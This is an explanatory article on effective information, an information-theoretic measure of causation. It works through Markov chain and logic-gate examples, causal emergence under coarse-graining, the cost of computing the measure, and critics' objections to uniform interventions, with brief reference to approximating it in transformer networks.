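# Effective information and its approximation in a single forward pass of a neural network

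## What effective information measures

Effective information (EI) measures, in bits, how strongly a system's present state determines what it does next. To compute it, an experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often, records what follows, and calculates how much information the outcomes provide about the states that were set. The measure comes from consciousness research in the early 2000s. Researchers have since applied it to complex systems in general and, recently, to artificial neural networks. *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency* (2025) proposes a proxy for EI that needs only a single run of a transformer, the type of network behind large language models.

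The exact computation works for systems of a few units. A modern neural network has far too many states to set each one, so researchers have to approximate its effective information, and the approximations differ considerably in which properties of the original measure they preserve.

### Observing and intervening

Swimwear sales in June help predict air conditioner sales in July. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses this example in a primer in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, to distinguish prediction from causation. A hot summer presumably drives both, so a shop that gave away ten thousand swimsuits in June would not sell more air conditioners in July. By contrast, pushing up a light switch turns on the bulb, even when the person pushes it for reasons that have nothing to do with the bulb.

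Reading the accounts is an observation, while pushing the switch is an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for interventions called the do-operator. The expression do(X = x) means that someone outside the system sets the variable X to x, regardless of what X would otherwise have been. This cuts X off from its usual causes, so any difference that then appears downstream comes from X.

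How much a switch controls a bulb is a matter of degree, and information theory supplies the unit. The entropy of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible values and p is the probability of each. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, gives the standard cases: a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair die log₂ 6 ≈ 2.59 bits, and a loaded die somewhat less. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces, on average, the entropy of another:

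I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X) = H(X) − H(X given Y)

Another example from Hoel's primer is a switch with a faulty bulb. The bulb is always off when the switch is down, and it is still off 20% of the time when the switch is up. An experimenter sets the switch by tossing a fair coin, so the bulb is on 40% of the time and has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Knowing that the switch is down leaves no uncertainty about the bulb, and knowing that it is up leaves 0.72 bits, for an average of 0.36 bits. The difference between 0.97 and 0.36, 0.61 bits, is the mutual information between switch and bulb.

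Suppose that nobody tosses the coin, and an observer watches a household in which the switch is up 1% of the time. The wiring is the same, but the mutual information in the observer's record is only 0.06 bits, because a bulb that is nearly always off has little entropy for the switch to account for. That figure depends on both what the switch does and how often people use it. EI removes the dependence on use by giving every intervention the same probability. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, likens this to a randomised trial, where the experimenter, not the patient's history, decides who gets the drug. The journal version, *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017), adds that how often someone uses a light switch has no bearing on its causal link to the bulb. Critics dispute whether equal probabilities are the right choice.

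### The definition

Let a system have n possible states, s₁ to sₙ. Its transition matrix is a table with one row per state, and row i holds the probabilities of each next state after do(S = sᵢ). The intervention distribution, I_D, is the list of probabilities with which the experimenter applies the interventions; for EI each is 1/n, the choice with maximum entropy. The effect distribution, E_D, is what comes out overall, which is simply the average of the rows. Then

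EI = I(I_D; E_D)

or, in a form that is easier to compute by hand,

EI = (1/n) Σᵢ D_KL(rowᵢ ‖ E_D)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), measures how far one probability distribution, p, departs from another, q. It is zero when the two are identical. Hoel calls the divergence for each state that state's effect information, which is the difference that putting the system into that state makes to its future.

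The two formulas always agree because the mutual information between any X and Y equals the average divergence between the distribution of Y given x and the overall distribution of Y. Here each x is an intervention with probability 1/n, the distribution of Y given x is a row of the table, and the overall distribution is the mean row.

Mutual information is symmetric, so EI can also be read backward, as the average number of yes-or-no questions that seeing the effect saves someone trying to guess the intervention. With n equally likely interventions, guessing without seeing the effect takes log₂ n questions, so EI lies between 0 and log₂ n.

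### Three chains with four states

Hoel illustrates the measure with three Markov chains, which are systems whose next state depends only on the current state. Each chain has the four states 00, 01, 10 and 11.

In the chain with the highest EI, 00 leads to 10, 01 leads to 00, 10 leads to 11 and 11 leads to 01, each with probability 1. Every state has exactly one predecessor, so every entry in the mean row is 1/4. The row for 00 has a single nonzero entry, 1, so its divergence from the mean row is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The other rows have the same divergence, so EI is 2 bits, the maximum for four states.

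The middle chain needs a table:

| Set the system to | Next: 00 | Next: 01 | Next: 10 | Next: 11 | Divergence from the mean row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 01 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Mean row | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | |

After 00 or 01, each of the three possible next states has a probability of 1/3, twice its share in the mean row. Each contributes 1/3 × log₂ 2 = 1/3 of a bit, for a total of 1 bit. After 10 or 11, the state 11 follows with probability 1, where the mean row has 1/2, which also gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. So EI is 1 bit. That bit is which pair the experimenter chose from, 00 and 01 or 10 and 11. The next state always shows the pair, but never which member of it was chosen.

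In the last chain, every entry of the transition matrix is 1/4, so the state the experimenter sets doesn't change the probabilities of the next state. Each row equals the mean row, so every divergence is zero and EI is 0 bits.

### Determinism and degeneracy

The middle chain falls short of 2 bits for two reasons. From 00 the next state is uncertain, which is noise. From 10 it is perfectly certain, but 11 leads to the same place, so someone who sees the result cannot recover the cause. Hoel has a coefficient for each:

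determinism = average of D_KL(rowᵢ ‖ uniform) ÷ log₂ n

degeneracy = D_KL(E_D ‖ uniform) ÷ log₂ n

"Uniform" stands for the distribution that gives every state 1/n. Determinism is 1 when each state leads to one particular next state and 0 when each leads anywhere at all. Degeneracy is high when the effects of different interventions pile up on a few states. The difference between the two coefficients is the effectiveness of the system, and

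EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

For the middle chain, the rows for 00 and 01 each diverge from uniform by log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits, and the rows for 10 and 11 each diverge by 2 bits. The average is about 1.21 bits, and dividing by log₂ 4 = 2 gives a determinism of 0.60. The mean row diverges from uniform by about 0.21 bits, so degeneracy is 0.10. Effectiveness is therefore 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 bits gives the 1 bit found above. The table compares this chain with the other two and with a fourth in which all four states lead to 00.

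| Chain | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state has its own successor | 1 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Hoel's middle chain | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 bit |
| Every state leads anywhere with probability 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Every state leads to 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The two zeros at the bottom have different causes. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) draws the same contrast between a small network of on-off units that always fire and one whose units fire at random. Neither network generates any effective information, so a low EI alone does not show whether a system is noisy or monotonous. The degeneracy coefficient measures only convergence that noise does not explain, so it is 0 for the purely random chain even though all of that chain's states have the same effects.

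*Engineering Emergence* (2025) describes determinism and degeneracy as information-theoretic generalisations of sufficiency and necessity, two concepts from the philosophy of causation. Determinism is high when causes suffice for their effects, and degeneracy is low when effects require their particular causes. The paper replaces degeneracy with its complement, specificity (1 − degeneracy), and works with determinism + specificity − 1, which equals determinism − degeneracy.

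The factor log₂ n makes EI depend on the size of the system. A working light switch and bulb form a system with two states, a determinism of 1 and a degeneracy of 0, so its EI is 1 bit. A dial with 256 settings, each producing a different brightness, has the same determinism and degeneracy but an EI of log₂ 256 = 8 bits. Hoel considers this dependence on size an advantage, since sufficiency and necessity alone do not distinguish the dial from the switch. But it also makes two EI values hard to compare unless the number of states in each system is known.

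### Where the measure came from

To measure how much one part of a network such as the brain can affect another, Tononi and Sporns (2003), in *Measuring information integration*, replaced one part with independent noise sources and measured the response of the rest. Tononi (2004) expressed the effective information from part A to part B as the mutual information between A at maximum entropy and B. He explains that this quantity is causal because B cannot influence A when A is pure noise, so any information they share must come from A's effect on B. The noise also runs through everything A could do, so the result covers all of A's possible effects, not only those that occur when the system runs by itself. Effective information depends on direction, since A may affect B strongly while B hardly affects A.

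To build a theory of consciousness, Tononi looked for the cut through a system where the effective information exchanged between the two parts is smallest relative to its maximum possible value. He took the effective information across that cut as the system's capacity to integrate information. This early work modelled neural systems as Gaussian processes, in which activity varies continuously and follows a bell curve. Balduzzi and Tononi later used units with discrete states and measured how much information a system generates by entering a particular state. In their network of three AND gates (units that switch on only if both inputs are on), the state 001 could have come from only one of the eight possible previous states and yields 3 bits, while 000 could have come from four of them and yields 1 bit.

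Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, dropped the division into parts. They set the whole system into every possible state and measured the information between those causes and their effects, which is the version worked through above. They wanted to compare descriptions of one system at different levels of detail, and called it causal emergence when a coarser description has higher EI. The definition has not changed since, and *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) still starts by applying a maximum-entropy intervention to the state at one moment and measuring its mutual information with the state at the next.

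### From chains to neural networks

An artificial neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another in layers. A typical layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A layer's outputs for a given input are its activations, and one run from the network's input to its output is a forward pass. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often single out a circuit, a subset of components that they think work together on one task.

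Intervening on a network means overwriting an activation with a chosen value partway through a forward pass and letting the pass continue. The notation do(X = x) still applies, but the possible states can no longer be listed as rows in a table, because a layer's state is a list of hundreds or thousands of real numbers.

Many of the estimates that need less computation rely instead on the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that gives the change in each output per small change in each input at one point. Take the function that turns two numbers a and b into their product and their sum. At a = 2 and b = 3, raising a by 0.01 raises the product by 0.03 and the sum by 0.01, while raising b by 0.01 raises them by 0.02 and 0.01. The Jacobian at that point therefore has the rows (3, 2) and (1, 1). If a is 10 instead, the slope of the product with respect to b is 10 rather than 2. The Jacobian thus describes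 the effects of all tiny interventions around one forward pass, but it may not predict the effects of large ones.

### What any computation has to fix

Computing EI involves few choices for a system with four discrete states, but for real-valued activations it requires choosing which interventions to apply, how much noise to assume (or how precisely to measure the effects), and what range of states to intervene over. The result can depend heavily on each choice.

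EI depends on which inputs are intervened on. Suppose that a unit is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Setting both inputs at random gives an EI of 1 bit, because together they fully determine the output. Setting only one, while the other varies at random, gives 0 bits, because the output is on half the time whichever value that input is set to. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* calls such joint contributions synergistic and separates them from what each input contributes alone. Any procedure that perturbs one activation at a time is liable to miss them.

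**How much noise, or what resolution.** Consider the map y = 2x, with x anywhere between 0 and 1 and no noise at all. Divide the range of x into 10 equal cells and the range of y into 10 matching ones, and each cell of x leads to its own cell of y, so EI is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. With 1,000 cells it is about 10 bits, and with a million about 20. Real numbers have no smallest cell, so the figure grows without limit. The same happens with y = x/1000, or with any other invertible map on real numbers. A perfectly exact reading of y always gives back x to infinitely many digits, and EI is infinite for a strong connection and a feeble one alike. (A computer stores finitely many digits, but then the result would mostly reflect the number format.)

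When precision is limited, functions with different slopes can have different EI. Suppose an experimenter sets x uniformly between 0 and 1 and can read y only in steps of 0.01. Under y = 2x, the outputs spread over 200 steps, so EI is log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. Under y = x/1000, they all land in one step, so EI is 0. Doubling the slope from y = 2x to y = 4x adds exactly 1 bit. Slope affects EI only relative to some noise or resolution, so the Gaussian formula for EI needs a noise level as well as a Jacobian. For a real network that runs without randomness, whoever computes EI has to assume that level.

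The EI of a continuous variable depends on the range of the interventions. Unlike a finite set of states, the real line has no uniform distribution, so the experimenter has to limit the interventions, either by bounding their range or, as Tononi and Sporns did with their noise sources, by limiting their variance. Suppose a unit copies its input between −1 and 1 and outputs the nearer limit for any input outside that range, again with a reading in steps of 0.01. Interventions spread evenly from −1 to 1 give an EI of about 7.6 bits. If they are spread from −100 to 100, 99% of them produce an output of −1 or 1, and EI drops to about 1.15 bits. Both figures are correct for the same unit. A natural range is harder to identify for a trained network, since some activations that an experimenter could set may never occur on any real input.

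The 2025 single-pass score assumes that interventions are small and equal in size in every direction, that the added noise is small and has one adjustable scale for the whole formula, and that the range is limited to the immediate surroundings of the current activations. *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency* therefore calls the score a proxy and reserves "true effective information" for the quantity defined through interventions.

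## Exact computation on small Markov chains and logic gates

For a system with a few discrete states, the transition matrix gives EI exactly. The same matrix gives the EI of coarser descriptions, which treat several states as one. In cases of causal emergence, a coarser description has higher EI than the full description, even though it contains less detail.

### Merging three states into one

*When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* gives an example with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 4 always leads back to itself.

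| Set the system to | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 | Divergence from the mean row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.415 bits |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.415 bits |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.415 bits |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 bits |
| Mean row | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | |

The average of the four divergences is 0.81 bits. We can get this figure more quickly by noticing that we can tell only one thing from the next state, which is whether the experimenter set state 4 or one of the other three. The experimenter sets state 4 a quarter of the time, so EI equals the entropy of a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time.

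We can now merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a single macrostate, M, and call the original states microstates. M always leads to M, and 4 always leads to 4. The result is a perfect two-state system, like the working light switch, and its EI is 1 bit.

Setting the system to M requires a definition, because the system can only ever be in one particular microstate. Hoel defines the coarse-grained intervention as an average:

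do(S_M = M) = (1/k) Σ do(S = sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the k microstates in M. In practice the experimenter sets one of the k microstates, chosen at random with equal probability, and averages the results over many trials. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that such averaging makes the intervention ambiguous. At the coarser level, EI gives M and 4 a probability of 1/2 each, so states 1, 2 and 3 now get 1/6 each instead of 1/4, and state 4 gets 1/2. The coin has become a fair one, and that accounts for the extra 0.19 bits.

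Causal emergence is this difference:

CE = EI(macro) − EI(micro)

If every possible grouping gives a negative value, the system shows causal reduction, and the most detailed description has the highest EI.

EI is effectiveness times log₂ n, and merging states lowers n, so a grouping raises EI only if effectiveness rises by a larger factor than log₂ n falls. In the four-state chain, log₂ n halves from 2 to 1 while effectiveness rises by a factor of about 2.5, from 0.41 to 1, so EI increases.

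Hoel also gives an eight-state version in which seven states each move to any of those seven with equal probability, while the eighth always stays put. He reports an EI of 0.55 bits, rising to 1 bit when the seven are merged. Direct calculation gives 0.54 bits before merging, the entropy of a coin that lands heads one time in eight, so the gain is 0.46 bits rather than the 0.45 he reports. The EI before merging falls as the group of randomly moving states grows. With 999 such states and one that stays put, it is about 0.01 bits, but merging the 999 still gives exactly 1 bit.

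The merged states do not have to behave identically. In another eight-state chain, Hoel gave each of the seven states its own transition probabilities, but none of the seven can lead to the eighth. The EI of that chain is 0.81 bits, and it again rises to 1 bit when the seven are merged.

### Gates without noise

Grouping raises EI in these chains by removing noise. A deterministic system has no noise, so its determinism is already 1 and grouping can raise its effectiveness only by lowering degeneracy.

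The journal version of *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* illustrates this with another four-state chain. States 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, and state 4 leads to itself. As before, the next state shows only whether the experimenter set the chain to state 4, so EI is 0.81 bits. This time the whole shortfall comes from a degeneracy of 0.59. Merging the first three states removes the degeneracy and raises EI to 1 bit.

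The 2013 paper, reprinted in Hoel's doctoral thesis, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016), has a larger example made of six AND gates. The gates form a ring of three pairs, and each gate takes its inputs from the two gates in the previous pair. Six on-off gates have 2⁶ = 64 states, so EI could be as high as 6 bits. But both gates in a pair turn on only if both gates in the previous pair were on, which is true in a quarter of all states, and otherwise both are off. Each pair therefore contributes 0.81 bits, for a total of 2.43 bits.

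Next, treat each pair as one unit that is on when both of its gates are on and off in every other case. Each of these larger units simply copies the one before it. Three units have eight states, each with its own successor, so EI is 3 bits. Hoel and colleagues split the gain into two parts:

gain from effectiveness = (eff_macro − eff_micro) × log₂ n_macro = (1 − 0.406) × 3 ≈ 1.78 bits

loss from size = eff_micro × (log₂ n_micro − log₂ n_macro) = 0.406 × (6 − 3) ≈ 1.22 bits

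The net gain is 0.57 bits before rounding the two parts.

In networks of units, only some groupings of states are allowed. Two gates may be combined into one unit that is "off" for 00, 01 and 10 and "on" for 11. Grouping 00 with 01 and 10 with 11 is not allowed, because the coarser description would still depend on which gate is which.

They tested other small networks too, some with noise and some that respond over more than one time step:

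| Network | EI, detailed | EI, grouped | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AND gates with noise | 1.15 bits | 1.55 bits | 0.29 → 0.78 |
| Six AND gates without noise | 2.43 bits | 3 bits | 0.41 → 1 |
| Two units that answer bursts with bursts | 1.38 bits | 2 bits | 0.34 → 1 |
| Nine neuron-like units in three clusters | 0.59 bits | 3.51 bits | 0.03 → 0.74 |

For the four noisy gates, 91% of the increase in effectiveness comes from less noise and the rest from lower degeneracy. The two burst units react to a pair of spikes in successive time steps, so looking only one step ahead gives 0.16 bits of effective information. Looking two steps ahead gives 1.38 bits, and treating two steps as one gives the full 2 bits. The neuron-like units have the largest gain, 2.92 bits. They fire spontaneously and somewhat unpredictably, but each cluster as a whole moves fairly reliably between being inhibited,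 receptive and bursting.

Grouping states cannot raise EI in a system where every state has a different successor, because effectiveness is already 1 and grouping only makes the system smaller. Hoel leaves open whether physics at the lowest level is like that, but adds that even if it is, any system open to its surroundings receives noise from outside. Grouping the states of an artificial neural network that runs without randomness could raise EI only by reducing degeneracy, as with the six AND gates.

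### A macroscale as an error-correcting code

It may seem odd that throwing away detail can increase information. Hoel explains it with a result that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1948. Shannon described a communication channel by a table with one row per input, listing the probabilities of each output. The sender cannot change the table, but can choose how often to use each input, and some choices get more information through than others. The channel capacity is the highest mutual information over all possible choices:

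C = max over p(X) of I(X; Y)

Shannon proved that suitable codes can send messages at any rate below a channel's capacity C with as few errors as one likes. A transition matrix has the same form as a channel's table of probabilities, with interventions as inputs and effects as outputs. Hoel therefore regards a macroscale as a code for this channel.

Suppose someone sends the message 00 10 11 01 00 11 through the four-state chain. In a code that uses every microstate, states 1 to 4 stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each step encodes 2 bits, so the message takes six steps. But the chain scrambles states 1, 2 and 3, which leaves the receiver with an average of 1.19 bits of uncertainty per step. Each of the message's four symbols other than 11 has a one in three chance of arriving correctly, so the whole message has a one in 81 chance of arriving intact. In the coarser code, any of the states 1, 2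 and 3 stands for 0, and state 4 stands for 1. The message takes twelve steps but always arrives intact. The capacity of this channel is one bit per step, so no code can do better in the long run.

Hoel calls the highest EI a system reaches under any permitted description its causal capacity. It cannot exceed the channel capacity, because each description sets one particular distribution of interventions over the microstates. It can be lower, because the permitted descriptions do not cover every possible distribution.

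Another of Hoel's chains shows the difference. Six of its eight states move to any of the eight with equal probability, and the other two always stay where they are. EI over all eight states is 0.63 bits. Hoel leaves the six random states out of the description and intervenes only on the other two, which gives 1 bit. Merging the six into one macrostate and keeping the other two raises EI to 1.21 bits. The channel capacity is 1.25 bits, which requires using the random states in 21% of interventions. A uniform distribution over the three macrostates uses them in a third of interventions, so EI falls slightly below capacity.

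For a network of eight units, Hoel estimated the channel capacity numerically, starting from millions of random input distributions. He compared it with the highest EI under several kinds of description, which could merge states, hold some units at a fixed value, or leave out others that still varied. The more of these options he allowed, the closer the highest EI came to the capacity.

The comparison with channels also shows when grouping states cannot increase EI. If every row of the matrix contains the same probabilities in some order, and all the columns have the same sum, setting every state equally often already reaches the channel capacity. For example, suppose eight states form two blocks of four, and each state leads to any state in its own block with equal probability. EI is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two blocks, but effectiveness rises from 1/3 to 1. Hoel (2026), in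 *Quantifying emergent complexity*, treats a case like this as evidence that EI underestimates causal emergence. His newer version of the theory drops the factor log₂ n and compares descriptions by effectiveness alone.

### The cost of listing the states

All of these systems have to be tiny because the transition matrix grows exponentially with the number of units. A system of n on-off units has 2ⁿ states, so its matrix has 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 4ⁿ entries. The six AND gates need 4,096 entries, 10 units need about a million, and 20 units need about 10¹², which would take up almost nine terabytes at eight bytes per entry.

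Deterministic systems need less computation because each state has only one successor. A list of 2ⁿ successors replaces the matrix, and EI is the entropy of the effect distribution. For 20 units, an ordinary computer can easily run the system the required million or so times, but each extra unit doubles the number of runs. A layer of 1,000 units would have about 10³⁰¹ states even if each unit had only two levels, and real activations have many more. An experimenter could set the system to a random sample of states, although sampling has its own drawbacks.

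### The cost of searching the groupings

Finding the best macroscale is a separate problem. The number of ways to divide a set of states into groups, called a Bell number, grows faster than exponentially. There are 15 groupings for 4 states, 4,140 for 8 and about 10¹⁰ for the 16 states of a system of four on-off units. For the 64 states of the six AND gates there are about 10⁶⁵, although the rule against telling gates apart excludes most of them.

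Some groupings can be ruled out without calculating their EI. A description with m states has an EI of at most log₂ m, so no description of the six gates with five or fewer states can exceed 2.43 bits. Larger systems still have far too many candidates to check, and Hoel concedes that exhaustive measurement is not feasible for complex physical or biological systems. Yuan, Jiang and colleagues (2023) write in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* that researchers must either choose a grouping beforehand or search for the one with the highest EI, which is hard in large systems. They also describe the Neural Information Squeezer, a machine learning method that trains a network to find a coarser description from data.

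*Engineering Emergence* checks every grouping for systems of up to eight states and uses a shortcut for larger ones. The shortcut starts with every state in its own group and works as follows:

1. Try merging every possible pair of groups and score each result.
2. Take the three merges with the highest scores. From each, keep making the best available merge until only one group is left, and record every grouping on the way.
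3. Go back, make the single best merge from step 1, and repeat the whole procedure from there.

The paper applies this procedure to networks with 40 states. A count of the steps gives roughly 300,000 scored groupings per network, including repeats, compared with about 10³⁵ possible groupings.

The greedy search always takes the merge that looks best at that step, so it may miss a grouping that raises effectiveness only after several merges. The paper constructs systems with such groupings. In a cycle of states that mostly lead from one to the next, merging states raises effectiveness sharply, but only once the whole cycle is merged. A greedy search finds this grouping only if its earlier merges happen to lead there.

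The score is also effectiveness rather than EI, and the two can move in opposite directions. For one six-state chain in the paper, merging the states into three well-chosen pairs raises effectiveness from 0.63 to 0.84, but EI, which is effectiveness times log₂ n, falls from about 1.63 bits to 1.33. Someone looking for causal emergence in the original sense would have to use EI as the score.

The search also doesn't reduce the size of the transition matrix. *Engineering Emergence* assumes that the entire matrix is known and correct. Its 40 states are also fewer than the six AND gates have. Hoel discusses another shortcut, which estimates the possible gain from the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions. This avoids searching the groupings but still requires the full matrix.

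## The dispute over uniform interventions

The definition of EI gives every intervention the same probability. Several critics reject that choice, and Hoel's newer theory no longer requires it. The dispute matters when approximating EI because the same system can have very different EI values under different intervention probabilities, so an estimate can be accurate only for a particular choice of probabilities.

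### The case for equal weights

Hoel compares uniform interventions to a randomised trial because they are meant to separate a mechanism from the statistics of its usual inputs. In *A primer on causal emergence*, he writes that weighting all states equally requires no prior knowledge of which states matter. It also includes every state, so a system in which most states make no difference gets a low score.

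One alternative to uniform interventions is to weight each state by how often the system visits it. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, object that this can hide causation. If every gate in a ring copies the state of the gate before it, and all of them start off, they stay off forever. The observed record then has no entropy because it contains only one state, so the mutual information is zero, even though switching on any gate would switch on the next. The same happens in any system that settles permanently into one state.

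This is a good argument for intervening, but a weaker one for equal weights. A trial needs random assignment but not equal groups, so it estimates the same effect if two thirds of the patients get the drug and one third a placebo. Mutual information, however, depends on the weights. For the faulty bulb, it would drop from 0.61 to 0.06 bits if the experimenter replaced the fair coin with one that lands on "up" 1% of the time. Either coin removes the influence of the system's history, so that aim doesn't determine which coin to use. Channel capacity also doesn't depend on how often people use the switch, and it doesn't assume equal weights.

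### Using the same weights at both scales

Merging the three randomly moving states of the four-state chain raised EI from 0.81 bits to 1 bit, but it also changed the weights on the four states from 1/4 each to 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2.

An experimenter can also apply the new weights without merging any states. The effects then have the same distribution as the interventions, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. After state 1, 2 or 3, each of the three possible next states has a probability of 1/3, twice its overall share, so the divergence is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. After state 4, the next state is always 4, which has an overall share of 1/2, so the divergence is again 1 bit. The full description therefore yields 1 bit, the same as the coarse one. Conversely, weights of 3/4 and 1/4 on the two macrostates lower the coarse description's effective information to 0.81 bits.

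| Weights on states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Four states | Two macrostates |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Causal emergence in Hoel's original sense is the difference between the top left and bottom right values. Neither row has a gain within it, so the extra 0.19 bits come from changing the weights.

In any system, the microstate determines the macrostate, so the macrostate cannot carry information that the microstate lacks. This is an instance of the data processing inequality. The coarse description carries at most as much information as the full one, and it carries less when the merged states differ in their effects. In Hoel's second eight-state chain, for example, the seven merged states have different transition probabilities. With half the weight on the eighth state and the rest spread evenly over the other seven, a direct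 calculation gives about 1.15 bits for the full description and 1 bit for the coarse one.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection in a June 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. He considers eight states, of which the first seven all lead to state 1 and state 8 leads to itself. EI is 0.54 bits for the eight states and 1 bit for two macrostates. He calls the gain "a normalization issue" because the theory requires uniform weights on both the microstates and the macrostates, even though the two distributions are incompatible. If the weights on the macrostates had to follow from those on the microstates, he argues, the case for causal emergence would fail.

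Eberhardt and Lee consider maximum entropy an artificial addition to the study of a natural system. They think experiments should determine whether it is relevant to any particular system.

### Hoel's replies

Hoel does not dispute the arithmetic, but in *A primer on causal emergence* he argues that it is wrong to compare scales using one shared set of weights. He illustrates this with the light switch. If the weights on a switch's positions had to follow from uniform weights on its microscopic arrangements, an experimenter would need to count atoms before measuring how well the switch controls the bulb. If "up" corresponded to three times as many arrangements as "down", a perfect switch would score 0.81 bits instead of 1. With 999 times as many, it would score about 0.01 bits, although it would control the bulb just as well.

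His second example is a system with four parts, A, B, C and D, and a coarser description that leaves out D. To use the same interventions for both descriptions, the experimenter would also have to not intervene on D in the detailed one, which would then no longer be the detailed description. More generally, Hoel says, applying microscale weights at the macroscale brings in knowledge of the microscale, and applying macroscale weights to the microstates treats them as if they were already grouped.

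These replies make a good case for giving "up" and "down" equal weight when the question is about the switch, but they do not show that the coarse description contains information missing from the detailed one. Someone who accepts equal weights on "up" and "down" can still spread each weight over the arrangements within that position, and the detailed description then does at least as well as the coarse one. Hoel considers this comparison unfair to the microscale, while Aaronson considers it the only fair test, so they disagree about which comparison to make, not about its result. Aaronson stood by his requirement in an update to his post after Hoel sent him a five-page response.

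In *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, Hoel anticipates another objection, that an experimenter imposes the emergence on the system. He answers that the interventions reveal a causal structure that already exists, and that nature may also intervene on systems at regular frequencies. Some of these natural interventions might be uniform over a particular macroscale. The four-state chain would be an example if its surroundings pushed it into state 4 half the time and into each of the other states a sixth of the time.

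Aaronson replies that unknown influences could produce many other distributions as well. Eberhardt and Lee conclude that the theory identifies potential emergence, and that one can learn only by observation whether a given system ever receives the inputs that would make that emergence actual. They compare this with channel capacity, which specifies how a sender should use a channel even if no sender uses it that way.

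Hoel thinks a stronger criticism is that nobody has proved EI is the best measure of causation, let alone the only one, so a better measure might not show emergence.

### Merging states that do different things

The main results of *Causal Emergence* concern what happens inside a macrostate and would matter even if everyone agreed on the weights. Eberhardt and Lee use total cholesterol as an example. If two kinds of cholesterol have opposite effects on heart disease, raising total cholesterol has no definite effect, because the result depends on which kind went up. Hoel's definition avoids this by averaging over the microstates with equal weights, as if every change in cholesterol were half one kind and half the other. Eberhardt and Lee call this ad hoc. Setting a thermostat, for example, would mean averaging over every arrangement of a room's molecules that gives the chosen temperature,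 including very uneven ones.

Maximising EI can merge states with very different transition probabilities. In Hoel's second eight-state chain, state 1 never leads to state 6 or 7, while state 4 leads to one of them with probability 3/7, yet EI is highest when states 1 and 4 are in the same group. By numerical search, Eberhardt and Lee found three-state chains in which maximising EI merges two states whose transition probabilities differ by a total of 0.8, out of a possible 2. If the probabilities change slightly, maximising EI no longer merges the two states, even though they are still more similar to each other than to the third.

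Eberhardt and Lee's other result is that merging states and skipping time steps do not commute, so the order of the two operations affects the outcome. For example, consider a deterministic chain in which state 1 leads to 2, state 2 leads to 3, and states 3 and 4 stay where they are. After one step, the effect distribution has 1/4 on state 2, 1/2 on state 3 and 1/4 on state 4, so EI is 1.5 bits, and no grouping does better. After two steps, states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 3. EI is now 0.81 bits, and merging the three raises it to 1 bit. An observer would therefore find causal emergence when looking at every other step but not when looking at every step. Eberhardt and Lee report that the two operations fail to commute for most transition matrices, so the best macroscale can depend on the rate of measurement.

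Two proposed remedies are to merge only states with similar effects and to group causes separately from effects. A goalkeeper who only needs to know whether the ball will go left or right can use a coarse description of the kick, but predicting the exact spot takes a detailed one. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports that some later work still maximises EI but also requires the macrostates to predict the microstates to a set accuracy.

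### Whether the emergence is more than a better description

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020), the philosopher Joe Dewhurst accepts that a coarse description can be more informative than a finer one. He distinguishes ontological emergence, in which new properties or powers appear at a higher level, from epistemic emergence, in which a higher-level description gives people more explanatory or predictive power. He argues that EI supports only epistemic emergence.

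Dewhurst's argument starts from interventionism, the view of causation behind EI, which holds that causes are things someone could manipulate to change their effects. This view was designed to make sense of scientific method, and he doubts that it can establish causal powers in any deeper sense. He also points out that every macroscale intervention changes the microscale. For example, setting the four-state chain to the macrostate M requires setting it to state 1, 2 or 3. Philosophers call such interventions fat-handed because they change more than their target. If M had some additional causal power, the same intervention should also produce a matching change among the microstates, but only the description has changed.

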